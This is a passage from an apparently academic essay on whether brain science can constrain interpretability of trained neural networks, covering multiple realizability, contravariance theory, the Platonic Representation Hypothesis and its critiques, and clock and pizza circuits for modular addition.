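Kuhn's example is Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth moves around the Sun. The physics of the time, which explained how stones fall, how water pumps work and why clouds drift slowly, depended on a stationary Earth at the centre of the universe. Agreement with other accepted theories alone would therefore clearly have favoured the old astronomy. Copernicus's system was not more accurate either, until Kepler drastically revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. It was simpler only in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to reproduce the broad pattern of the planet's motion. It did not save astronomers any work in calculating a planet's position.

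If astronomers had treated agreement with physics as a requirement, they would have rejected a theory that was closer to the truth, and Kepler might never have improved it. The cytologists' established view of chromosomes was also wrong, but in that case the conflict between the fields was useful because it prompted someone to check. If two claims really are incompatible, at least one of them is false, but the conflict doesn't show which. Coherence is also symmetric in Thagard's theory, so a conflict between an account of a network and a theory of the brain counts against both, and the one with less support of its own should usually be given up. That may well be the theory of the brain, since experiments on networks are much easier to do. This is a good reason to reject the strictest of the four grades of constraint, on which an explanation of a network must agree with brain science.

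### When two accurate models do not fit together

Weiskopf has a more basic objection to the mapping requirement. He argues that a psychological model and a neural model can both be accurate about the same brain and still not fit together as descriptions of one mechanism.

On his reading, fitting them together requires localisation, meaning that each element of the psychological model must correspond to its own distinct part of the brain. The evidence suggests that the brain is not organised this way. A review of 35 brain-imaging studies found that, on average, each task involved 3.3 areas of the cortex and each area was involved in 3.4 tasks. Later reviews, covering more than a thousand tasks, found that the brain tends to use the same regions for different purposes by connecting them in different combinations. What a region does may also depend on which other regions are active at the time.

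This overlap matters because some neuroscientists have used brain data to decide which psychological categories are real. Russell Poldrack suggested that psychologists should reconsider whether two mental processes are really different if brain activity distinguishes both from a third process but not from each other. He and several colleagues tried this on processes involved in self-control. Patterns of brain activity separated most of them fairly well, but did not clearly separate task switching from either response selection or response inhibition, which cast doubt on task switching as a category.

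Weiskopf thinks this inference is unsafe, because two distinct processes could share nearly all of their brain regions. He prefers to ask whether a component of a model works like a control on a machine, so that changing it has large, specific and predictable effects. Psychologists can test this without looking at the brain, for instance by overloading one supposed component with a second task and seeing whether performance suffers in the way the model predicts. If the component passes such tests, Weiskopf sees no reason to give it up just because the neural model has different controls.

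Bantegnie (2017), in *Commentary: Integrative Modeling and the Role of Neural Constraints*, replies that mechanistic philosophers never had to accept one-to-one localisation. A single network of brain regions can perform several functions, as long as the different activities of its parts explain how. Better imaging might one day distinguish those activities, and then Poldrack's kind of inference would work.

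The reply seems right as a defence of mechanistic explanation, but in practice it greatly weakens the demand for agreement. If one function can be spread over many regions and one region can have many functions, failing to find a separate region for task switching is poor evidence against task switching. Neuroscientists would have to describe brain activity in far more detail before they could rule out a psychological model. Both models in this dispute are at least models of the same brain.

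Williams and colleagues take a similar view of artificial networks. They doubt there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and suggest judging each division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change what the network does. If they are right, two explanations that divide the same network differently may both be good, and a mismatch between either one and a model of the brain is even harder to interpret.

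### Brains and networks are different objects

In the memory research, the claims of different fields had to fit together because they were about parts of one system. A mouse's NMDA receptors are parts of its synapses, its synapses are parts of its hippocampus, and the mouse uses its hippocampus to find the platform. Visual cortex and InceptionV1 have no parts in common, so if cortical cells detected curves by one method and unit 3b:379 by another, both descriptions could be true.

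This undermines most of the arguments for coherence. None of Darden and Maull's four relations holds between a cortical cell and a unit in InceptionV1. The cell is not the unit's location or its material, the two are not the structure and function of one thing, and the cell's firing does not cause the unit's activity. The cell is also not at a lower level than the unit, because levels in Craver's sense, as Miłkowski explains, relate a whole to its parts. The mapping requirement does not help either, because it requires a model to match the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and when a network produces the behaviour, that mechanism is inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi already require explanations to refer to real entities within the network, and researchers can check this without knowing anything about brains.

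Thagard's theory does have a principle that applies to separate objects. In *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, he states that two hypotheses cohere if they are analogous and explain analogous things. An account of how the cortex detects curves could therefore support a similar account of 3b:379. An earlier version of the principle, which Mills and Gutierrez (2016) quote in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, added that "when similar phenomena are explained by dissimilar hypotheses, the hypotheses incohere". The later version leaves this out, and there is a good case for doing so. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time, but the clock's pendulum is no objection to an account of the watch that leaves pendulums out.

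Another possibility is to look for principles that many systems share. In *The unity of neuroscience*, Levy (2016) considers Craver's mosaic too modest an ideal and proposes a unity that does not depend on levels, based instead on patterns of connection, standard computations and design principles that recur in nervous systems. Such principles could in theory apply to artificial networks too, but someone would have to show that they do.

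Biologists also apply findings from one object to another. The evidence about memory came from a human patient, rats and mice, and researchers can treat results from one of these species as evidence about another because all three inherited the hippocampus from a common ancestor. Fields that study different objects can therefore be asked to agree, but only if there is a reason to think that the objects work in the same way. Brains and artificial networks have no common ancestor, so the reason would have to come from the tasks they share or from the processes that shaped them.

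## Do those grounds hold for a system that people engineered?

Brains and artificial networks did not inherit the same parts, so any similarity in how they work must have another cause. A unit in a network passes on a single number, while a neuron sends electrical pulses called spikes. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which neuroscientists commonly regard as biologically implausible. Evolution had to build brains from a limited repertoire of genes and proteins, and an animal has to find the energy to run its brain. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, note that language models also learn from up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), thousands of times more than a child usually encounters. The two kinds of system could still work alike despite these differences, but nothing described so far requires it.

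Two systems that represent the same things can still need different algorithms if they face different physical constraints. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Marr's remark that several algorithms can often carry out the same process on the same representation, and that a slightly less efficient one may be more robust. A brain might need the more robust algorithm because it loses cells over a lifetime, while a network stored on a chip could do without it.

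### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers call the general form of this objection multiple realizability, the thesis that quite different mechanisms can produce the same function or mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1967 against philosophers who identified every kind of mental state with some kind of brain state. In the entry's examples, pain is a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a properly programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Jerry Fodor extended the point to other sciences in 1974. People can pay with coins, banknotes or a signed cheque, and economists can state laws about payment although physics has no useful description of what all payments have in common. If quite different mechanisms can also recognise curves, we can learn little about how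 InceptionV1 does it from how the cortex does.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* surveys later writers who doubt that this happens as often as Putnam and Fodor supposed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the examples depend on describing mental states in much less detail than brains. Someone who thinks that an octopus and a human share the state of hunger, for instance, is describing hunger very coarsely and their brains very finely. The two animals no longer share a state if their hunger is described as finely as their brains, and they may no longer differ in mechanism if their brains are described as coarsely as their hunger.

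According to the review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro count different mechanisms as multiple realizations of a function only if the differences are relevant to that function. Clocks with brass and steel pendulums, for example, keep time in the same way, so the difference in metal does not count. Polger and Shapiro also exclude imaginary cases, such as the android Commander Data in *Star Trek*. In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, they conclude that real evidence of multiple realization is harder to find than most philosophers have assumed.

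By this standard, a brain and a network count as different only if they take different steps, regardless of whether they are made of cells or silicon. But the shortage of examples among animals is weak evidence about networks, because animals may share mechanisms through common descent. At least two different algorithms can compute even a function as simple as XOR. Anyone who expects brains and networks to agree has to explain why object recognition should allow less choice of algorithm than XOR does.

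### What engineers choose and what training produces

Understanding how a mechanical cash register adds does not require studying how people add, because engineers chose the steps the machine follows. The engineers of InceptionV1 chose its number of layers, its training photographs, how to measure its errors and how to adjust its weights, but the curve detector in layer 3b formed during training without anyone choosing to put it there.

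This makes trained networks more like products of evolution than the word "engineered" suggests. Cao and Yamins (2021), in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, set out the parallel as follows:

| | Image network | Visual system |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers of units, laid out by engineers | Anatomy |
| Objective | Fewer errors in labelling photographs | Behaviour that helps the animal survive and reproduce |
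| Learning rule | Gradient descent | Evolution, then development and learning |

The architectures are not wholly independent. Image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, much as each area of visual cortex treats different parts of the visual field in similar ways. Cao and Yamins point out that the people who built the most brain-like networks wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly any neuroscience, but were using designs that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier. That borrowing could explain a resemblance in the overall layout, but it cannot explain one in what the individual units learn, since the weights start out random.

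### Hard tasks have fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins argue that a difficult task can make up for the lack of a common ancestor. They call one task harder than another if every system that solves the first also solves the second. For example, many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but only some of those could also sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. The harder task therefore has fewer solutions, an inverse relation that Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle.

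Monkeys and people recognise objects quickly and accurately in cluttered scenes, and so do some networks. If only a few mechanisms can do this, the brain and the network have probably ended up with similar ones, just as several lineages of animals separately evolved fins for swimming. Cao and Yamins draw this conclusion to justify using networks to explain brains, but similarity is symmetric. If the task forces a brain and a network towards the same mechanism, a finding about the brain is also evidence about the network.

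Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle a tautology. By their definition, a harder task cannot have more solutions, but it does not follow that the remaining solutions are more alike. Suppose that an easy task has ten solutions, nine of them nearly identical and one very different. Two solutions picked at random will be alike 80 per cent of the time. If a harder version of the task eliminates eight of the nine, the two left are very different. Researchers have to compare systems that solve hard tasks to find out whether those tasks leave a cluster of similar solutions or a few scattered ones.

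The principle also does not apply to features that the task did not require. Cao and Yamins describe a case in which a task has several possible solutions but only one ever evolved. Descendants may then keep that solution for a very long time because their development depends on it, even if a different one would have worked as well. If rats and monkeys share a circuit, they may have inherited it, and there would then be no reason to expect it in a network. A circuit that evolved separately in distant lineages would be a better guide to what the task requires.

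### What counts as the same mechanism?

No artificial network has the same mechanism as a brain if the comparison includes every ion channel. Kaplan and Craver require a model to map onto a mechanism, but their requirement, known as 3M, does not specify how much detail to ignore. In the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins add two conditions to 3M and call the result 3M++.

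First, the description that the two systems share must be runnable. Given new inputs of the kind the real system receives, it must produce the behaviour that researchers want to explain. This sets a minimum level of detail. A diagram with one box for each area of the visual cortex leaves out too much, because it cannot recognise anything in a photograph. A description of how strongly each cell fires may be enough, even if it omits the chemistry and the timing of individual spikes. Engineers make a similar choice when they describe a computer chip as logic gates and ignore the continuous voltages underneath.

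The second condition is that a network must match an animal's brain in the same way that another animal of the same species does. Monkeys do not have identical neurons, so neuroscientists predict the response of a neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the responses of many neurons in the same area of another:

response of neuron *i* in monkey T = a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … + aₘnₘ

Here n₁ to nₘ are the responses of the neurons in monkey S to the same image, and the weights a₁ to aₘ stay fixed from image to image. A network meets the condition if its units can replace monkey S's neurons in the sum and work as well. Cao and Yamins treat such weighted sums, or linear maps, as a choice that better data could overturn. Even so, the condition excludes some networks. In theory, a network with one enormous hidden layer can approximate whatever a deep network computes, but its single layer could not match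 a whole series of brain areas in this way.

Some networks perform very well but fail 3M++. Cao and Yamins give the example of networks that use a protein's genetic sequence to predict how it folds. Nobody supposes that their layers correspond to the cellular machinery that builds the protein or to the physical forces that fold it. Predicting protein structure is very hard, so a task's difficulty alone does not produce a shared mechanism. The two systems must also have similar resources, so the argument about vision depends on the resemblance between layers of units and areas of cortex.

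A match that satisfies 3M++ may still provide little information about any one unit. Neuroscientists describe the edge-responsive cells in the first visual area with mathematical patterns called Gabor filters. Cao and Yamins acknowledge that a linear map can turn a population of such filters into one that contains none. A network layer could therefore match a brain area as a population even if no single unit did what any single cell does. Cao and Yamins also doubt that brains have anything like Marr's algorithmic level, a series of steps that a person could state concisely. Interpretability researchers usually want such an account, but two systems could have the same mechanism under 3M++ without anyone having an algorithm to attribute to either.

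Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer a standard for sharing an algorithm. A system implements an algorithm if its states translate into the algorithm's states and interventions on the two have matching effects:

translation(result of intervening on the system) = result of the matching intervention on the algorithm

Their example is an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and finally whether those two answers agree. They describe a small network that implements it, in which the answer to the first check corresponds to whether two particular hidden units have the same value. By this standard, a brain and a network would share an algorithm if both implemented it, whatever they were made of.

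It is hard to decide which translations to allow. Geiger and colleagues show that relabeling the states of a circuit that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs can produce the circuit that compares the pairs first. With enough freedom to relabel, a researcher could find the same algorithm in systems that most people would say work differently. One principled limit is Cao and Yamins's rule, which permits only the kind of mapping that relates one animal to another.

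### From populations to single units

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned part of the argument into theorems about networks. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one network's layer into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. The first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has a counterpart in the other network.

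The reason lies in the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. Plotted against its input, such a unit's output is flat up to zero and then rises, so the graph has a bend. A linear map can stretch or tilt a graph but cannot remove a bend. If the units of the two networks bent in different places, their next layers could not be linearly related, so the bends have to coincide. For a layer of *d* units, this gives a minimum for the share that match:

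share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here *m* is the fewest units that a network of the same general design needs in that layer to do the task equally well. It serves as a measure of how hard the task is. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, at least 60 per cent of the layer's units match, but if the task requires only 50, the guaranteed minimum falls to 5 per cent.

The second theorem does not assume that the earlier layers are already aligned. Under this theorem, if two networks agree up to a linear map at their last layer and contain no redundant units, their earlier layers must also match unit by unit, except at weight settings that have probability zero if all settings are equally likely. Someone who wanted to use visual cortex to interpret unit 3b:379 would need this kind of match. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable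 for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

Yamins and Nayebi present two assumptions to test, that real networks and brains are minimal and that training does not favour the exceptional settings. The guarantee also weakens when the match at the last layer is imperfect, because the error can grow with each step back. For example, in a layer of 1,000 units, with a small mismatch of 0.1 at the end and a strict standard of 0.9 for counting two units as matched, their formula guarantees that 99.6 per cent of units match one layer back if the error can at most double at each step. Five layers back, it guarantees nothing, although units might still match. These numbers are only illustrative, since Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated how fast the error can grow in any standard architecture.

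### Spare capacity

Large networks seem to violate the condition that nothing be redundant. Cao and Yamins recommend networks that are "just large enough" for the task. The networks that learned to combine shuffles illustrate how extra capacity can allow solutions that a tighter limit would exclude. Such a network with 50 units has room for the common four-dimensional representation but not for the rare one, which needs at least 100 units, while one with 200 units has room for either.

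Yamins and Nayebi reply that the total number of weights is the wrong thing to count, because a network may have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They also point out that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. That is a reasonable argument against assuming that most units are idle, but it does not show how many are indispensable. A thousand new units might reduce a model's errors no more than a hundred better-organised ones would have. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating the number of indispensable units by pruning units or retraining narrower networks. Until someone does this for a large language model, the theorem gives no particular reason to expect the model's units to match anything in a brain.

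### Is next-token prediction a task that brains face?

The argument also assumes that the brain and the network solve the same task. This is roughly true of object recognition, although InceptionV1 has to distinguish more breeds of dog than any monkey does. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. No one person could do this across the whole collection, which includes computer code and documents in many languages. People anticipate words when they listen or read, but they also have to work out what a speaker wants and decide what to say in return.

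This creates a dilemma for anyone who applies contravariance to language models. Predicting all that text is hard, so the task may have few solutions, but human brains are not among them. Brains do solve narrower tasks that people and models share, such as making a verb agree with its subject, but those tasks are much easier and probably have many more solutions. The argument would be strongest for demanding abilities that people and models share, such as following a long story, provided the difficulty comes from the shared ability itself, not from the rest of the training text.

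Suzuki and Sugawara apply 3M++ directly to language models and conclude that current ones do not meet it. They take the first condition to require the same type of input that people receive and broadly human patterns of behaviour, and the second to require a meaningful correspondence with neural mechanisms. They still think that a language model can show how an ability could arise in principle. For example, a model that learns a grammatical pattern without innate knowledge of grammar is evidence against the claim that children could not learn it without such knowledge. Because this result concerns what is possible, it does not require the model to work as a child's brain does, and it does not justify inferring the model's mechanism from the child's.

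A weaker argument does not need a shared task. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks trained on different tasks come to represent the world similarly because it is the same world. Yamins and Nayebi find this intriguing but expect it to produce much less agreement than a shared task would. Its support so far comes mostly from measurements rather than proofs.

### Closer neighbours than neuroscience

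Even if a shared task makes brains informative, other sciences may have more to say about a trained network. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, observe that researchers know all four ingredients of a network's training: its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The basic learning rule, gradient descent, fits on one line:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the error

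The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of each step. Researchers can record every weight and every error as training proceeds. Simon and colleagues think networks are hard to understand because these ingredients interact in complex ways. They expect a theory of that interaction, which they call learning mechanics, to become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology.

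On this view, learning theory, optimisation and the statistics of the training data are more closely connected to an explanation of a network than neuroscience is. One of Darden and Maull's grounds for connecting two fields is that one studies the causes of what the other describes, and training, not any cell in an animal's cortex, caused 3b:379 to have its weights. Findings about training can also rule explanations out. In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little during training that its units keep roughly the features they started with. If a network was in that regime, training cannot have built a curve detector in it, even if visual cortex contains curve detectors.

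As Cao and Yamins recount, Olshausen and Field trained a one-layer network in 1996 to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low. The network developed edge-detecting filters much like those of cells in the primary visual cortex. That suggests that both brains and networks detect edges because of the structure of natural images and the need to encode them with little activity. Anyone who can derive edge detectors from those facts learns little more about the network from hearing that monkeys have them too, because the brain is then only an indirect source of information about the images and the task.

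Indirect information is still useful when direct information isn't available, as is the case for most of what networks do. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics mainly describes coarse, aggregate quantities, such as how a network's error changes with its size, and that realistic datasets have so far defied simple characterisation. We can't use a law about total error to tell whether unit 3b:379 detects curves. No one can yet derive the units of a middle layer from a million photographs without training the network. Cells in visual cortex developed under some of the same demands as those units, so if the brain and the network do converge, the cells may reveal something about those demands that no theory of the data can yet supply.

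## Do brains and trained networks arrive at similar representations?

If a shared task or a shared world pushes brains and networks towards the same solution, their internal activity should be similar when they receive the same inputs. Whether it is matters to interpretability researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists universality among the core hypotheses of their field. The evidence is mixed, partly because different measures of similarity give conflicting results.

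### Measuring alignment

Representational alignment is a measured similarity between the internal activity of two systems given the same inputs. A network layer might have 512 units and a brain scan several thousand measurement points, and nothing indicates which unit to compare with which point. The common measures deal with this problem in different ways.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead of units. Suppose we show four photographs to a network and to a person in a scanner, and calculate how much the activity differs between each pair of photographs. The numbers here are invented:

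| Pair | Distance in network | Rank | Distance in brain | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Car, truck | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Dog, car | 6 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Cat, car | 7 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Cat, truck | 8 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Dog, truck | 9 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns of ranks. Four ranks differ by 1, so the squared differences add up to 4, and with six pairs the score is

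1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × (6² − 1)) ≈ 0.89

A score of 1 would mean both systems put the pairs in the same order, and a score near 0 would mean the orders are unrelated.

Linear regression predicts activity in one system from a weighted sum of activity in the other. Cao and Yamins use it to compare two monkeys. Researchers fit the weights on some images and test the predictions on others. Regression is more lenient than RSA, because the weights can amplify a pattern that is faint in one system and ignore everything else.

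For each input, nearest-neighbour measures list the *k* inputs that each system treats as most similar to it and calculate the share that appears in both lists. In the table, with *k* = 1, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both systems (the cat's is the dog, the car's is the truck), so the score is 1, although the RSA score was below 1.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim about convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the reality that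 produced them.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weak ones did. They also gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, though agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

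Their main explanation is the contravariance principle, applied to networks that learn more and more tasks. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution. They expect brains to converge with networks too, because evolution and training posed similar problems. But they acknowledge that different inputs can carry different information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so the representations of a system that only touches things may never fully match those of one that sees them.

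### Changing the measure and the sample

Two papers from 2026 re-examined this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give bigger networks higher scores even when the representations being compared are unrelated. Wider networks can score higher because even two sets of random numbers look somewhat alike when there are many units and few inputs. Depth also matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

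Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high a score can get by chance. They took as a threshold the level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

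Anything below the threshold counts as zero. For instance, an observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 shrinks to 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the main directions in which activity varies, rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. The correction reduced this correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. As models improve, their representations seem to become more alike in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

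*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) showed that the surviving result depends on the size of the sample. The original test used 1,024 images with captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours were the nearest 1 per cent. With so few candidates, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If the sample contains only two cars, both models might match one with the other. With thousands of cars, the vision model may pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

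When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidates to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in pools of a million or more, so a larger pool does not by itself eliminate agreement. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1 per cent of the pool, agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable as the pool grew. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange items differently within them. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail in the text does not fully explain the mismatch.

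A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which would be less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale. This is a good objection to the claim that all networks are converging on a single representation, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that they partly agree. Later papers have also found that results depend on how agreement is defined. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that alignment across 204 model pairs weakens steadily as the measure requires closer agreement, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that four studies with different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

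These results weaken comparisons between animals and image networks less than they might seem to, because both receive images and the agreement between two vision models held up. Using visual cortex to interpret a language model would be much riskier. Even for image networks, though, researchers can't repeat the 15-million-item test on a brain, because no one can lie in a scanner for that long. Comparisons with brains usually use a few hundred or a few thousand images, too few to include many that differ only in fine detail.

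### Dimensions that networks share with people

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined which parts of a network's activity resemble the brain's. They used scans of eight people who had each viewed the same 872 photographs. They split the activity of each network layer into dimensions, the independent directions along which it varies, and gave each dimension two scores. Universality is how well a typical other network predicts the dimension by linear regression, and brain similarity is how well the scans predict it. They did this for four sets of networks:

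| Networks that differ in | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation between the two scores | Same, allowing for size of dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, with no training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The last column adjusts for how much activity varies along each dimension, because dimensions with more variation tend to be more universal. The relationship weakens but does not disappear. The untrained networks have the highest correlations, but a correlation shows only that the two scores rise together. Learning still matters, because the dimensions that trained networks share resemble the brain much more than those that untrained networks share.

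Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures. The resemblance to the brain is concentrated in a small minority, and Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on that resemblance. A network can therefore have a high overall alignment score even if most of it has no known counterpart in the brain. Chen and Bonner also discarded information about where in the image a feature appeared, so their result concerns what the systems represent, not how they map space.

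The organisers of a debate at CCN (2025), a conference on computational neuroscience, asked whether features that networks do not share must also be misaligned with the brain. In Chen and Bonner's data they mostly are, since hardly any dimensions resembled the brain unless they were also common among networks. This weakens the case for using brains to interpret networks, because a researcher could find most of the brain-like dimensions in a network by comparing it with other networks, which is much cheaper than scanning people.

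*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) supports the link between universality and brains with a larger set of 162 models. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. Further training to match human judgements made eight of nine models more universal. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues developed a way to select sentences and images on which networks agree more or less with one another. They concluded that networks match brains because high-performing networks and brains converge on the same representations.

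*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), another study of individual images, found less agreement between brains and networks. It measured how consistently different people's brains represent each image, and how consistently different networks do. The two were largely unrelated, even in the high-level visual areas that should be most like object-recognition networks. Brain scans are noisy, which would weaken any such relationship. But if brains and networks shared one representation of the world, we would expect the images represented most consistently across brains to be represented most consistently across networks too.

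### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, but it cannot see red. Biologists call the part of the world that an organism can perceive and act on its *Umwelt*. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which depends on constraints such as its senses, body, goals and energy supply. For a network, the constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. Under this hypothesis, the representations of two systems align to the extent that their constraints overlap.

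This predicts partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations, but it allows for universal ones too. Sight, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so perhaps every animal represents obstacles. The dispute is over how common such cases are and what the remaining differences mean. Bosch and colleagues describe the universality view as treating a representation that other good systems lack as noise or a sign of incomplete learning. They think it may instead be a good solution to a different problem.

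Many differences between brains and trained networks are systematic. Most conventionally trained image networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. Better performance does not always make a network more like the brain. Representations also vary within a single brain. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* found a characteristic pattern of activity in most areas of the human visual pathway but not in certain higher ones. Networks trained without labels had the pattern too, and lost it when researchers trained them further on a specific task.

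Such differences count against the idea that all existing systems share one representation, but the Platonic hypothesis is that systems converge as they become more capable. A defender could say that networks that rely on texture aren't yet capable enough to have converged. Bosch and colleagues doubt that more brain capacity and more data would give a bee human representations, because its other constraints would remain. They also think that speculating about unlimited scale does little to explain the differences that exist now.

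Researchers could get better evidence by changing one constraint at a time. For example, they could train groups of networks that differ only in their objective, at increasing sizes. If the differences between the groups shrank as the networks grew, that would favour universality. If each group kept representations that all its members learned and the other groups lacked, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis. Chen and Bonner's universality score cannot settle this because it is a median. If three of eight other networks predicted a dimension perfectly and five could not predict it at all, the dimension would score zero, the same as noise. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that the unshared dimensions could be remnants of the random starting weights or strategies that particular networks learned.

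Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose a similar experiment to test their explanation that brains and networks both need compact representations that keep working when conditions change. They would hold the data and architecture fixed and vary how conditions change during training. If alignment with the brain comes only from similar images, tasks and architecture, a network's ordinary accuracy should largely account for it. If their explanation is right, networks trained on the kinds of change that animals experience should match brains better than accuracy alone would predict.

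### Clocks, pizzas and doughnuts

A brain is unlikely to be a good guide to the circuits of networks in general if networks with the same task do not even agree with one another. The most discussed test case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 59 hours numbered from 0, for example, 58 + 3 = 2. Trained networks place each number *a* on a circle at an angle

θₐ = 2π*f a* / 59

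where *f* determines how many times the numbers wind around the circle. A network typically learns several circuits, each with its own *f*.

In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks built like language models learned two different algorithms for this task, depending on a detail of their design. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it treats the two numbers as arrows from the centre of the dial and adds the arrows. On a twelve-hour dial, the arrows to 1 and 3 add to a long arrow pointing at 2, and doubling 2 gives the answer, 4. The arrows to 1 and 7 point in opposite directions and cancel out, so a network that uses this method needs another circuit with a different *f* for such pairs.

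Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, conclude that the two designs in fact learn the same algorithm. Earlier work had found that a typical first-layer unit receives an input of the form

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where training sets the shifts φ and ψ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at all the units with the same *f* together. If φ equals ψ in every unit, the whole group depends on just two quantities:

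cos θₐ + cos θ_b and sin θₐ + sin θ_b

These are the coordinates of the summed arrow. Plotting them for every pair of inputs gives a filled disc, the "pizza". If φ and ψ are independent, the group depends on the two cosines and two sines separately, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the Clock representation cannot occur in the first layer.

They checked this on 703 trained networks. The supposed Clock and Pizza designs were almost indistinguishable, and both had closely matching shifts. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had released as a Clock contained the disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side rather than added together, learned the torus.

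Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the torus and the disc as one family, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. They argue that universality therefore still holds, at least for modular addition, the only task they studied. This removes the best-known counterexample, but the disc and the torus still differ in ways that affect the computation. Units in a disc network respond most strongly when the two numbers are close together on the circle, while those in a torus network respond about equally to all pairs. Whether the networks count as having similar representations depends on whether that difference matters. The two accounts of the shuffling networks likewise looked incompatible until Wu and colleagues found a description that covered both.

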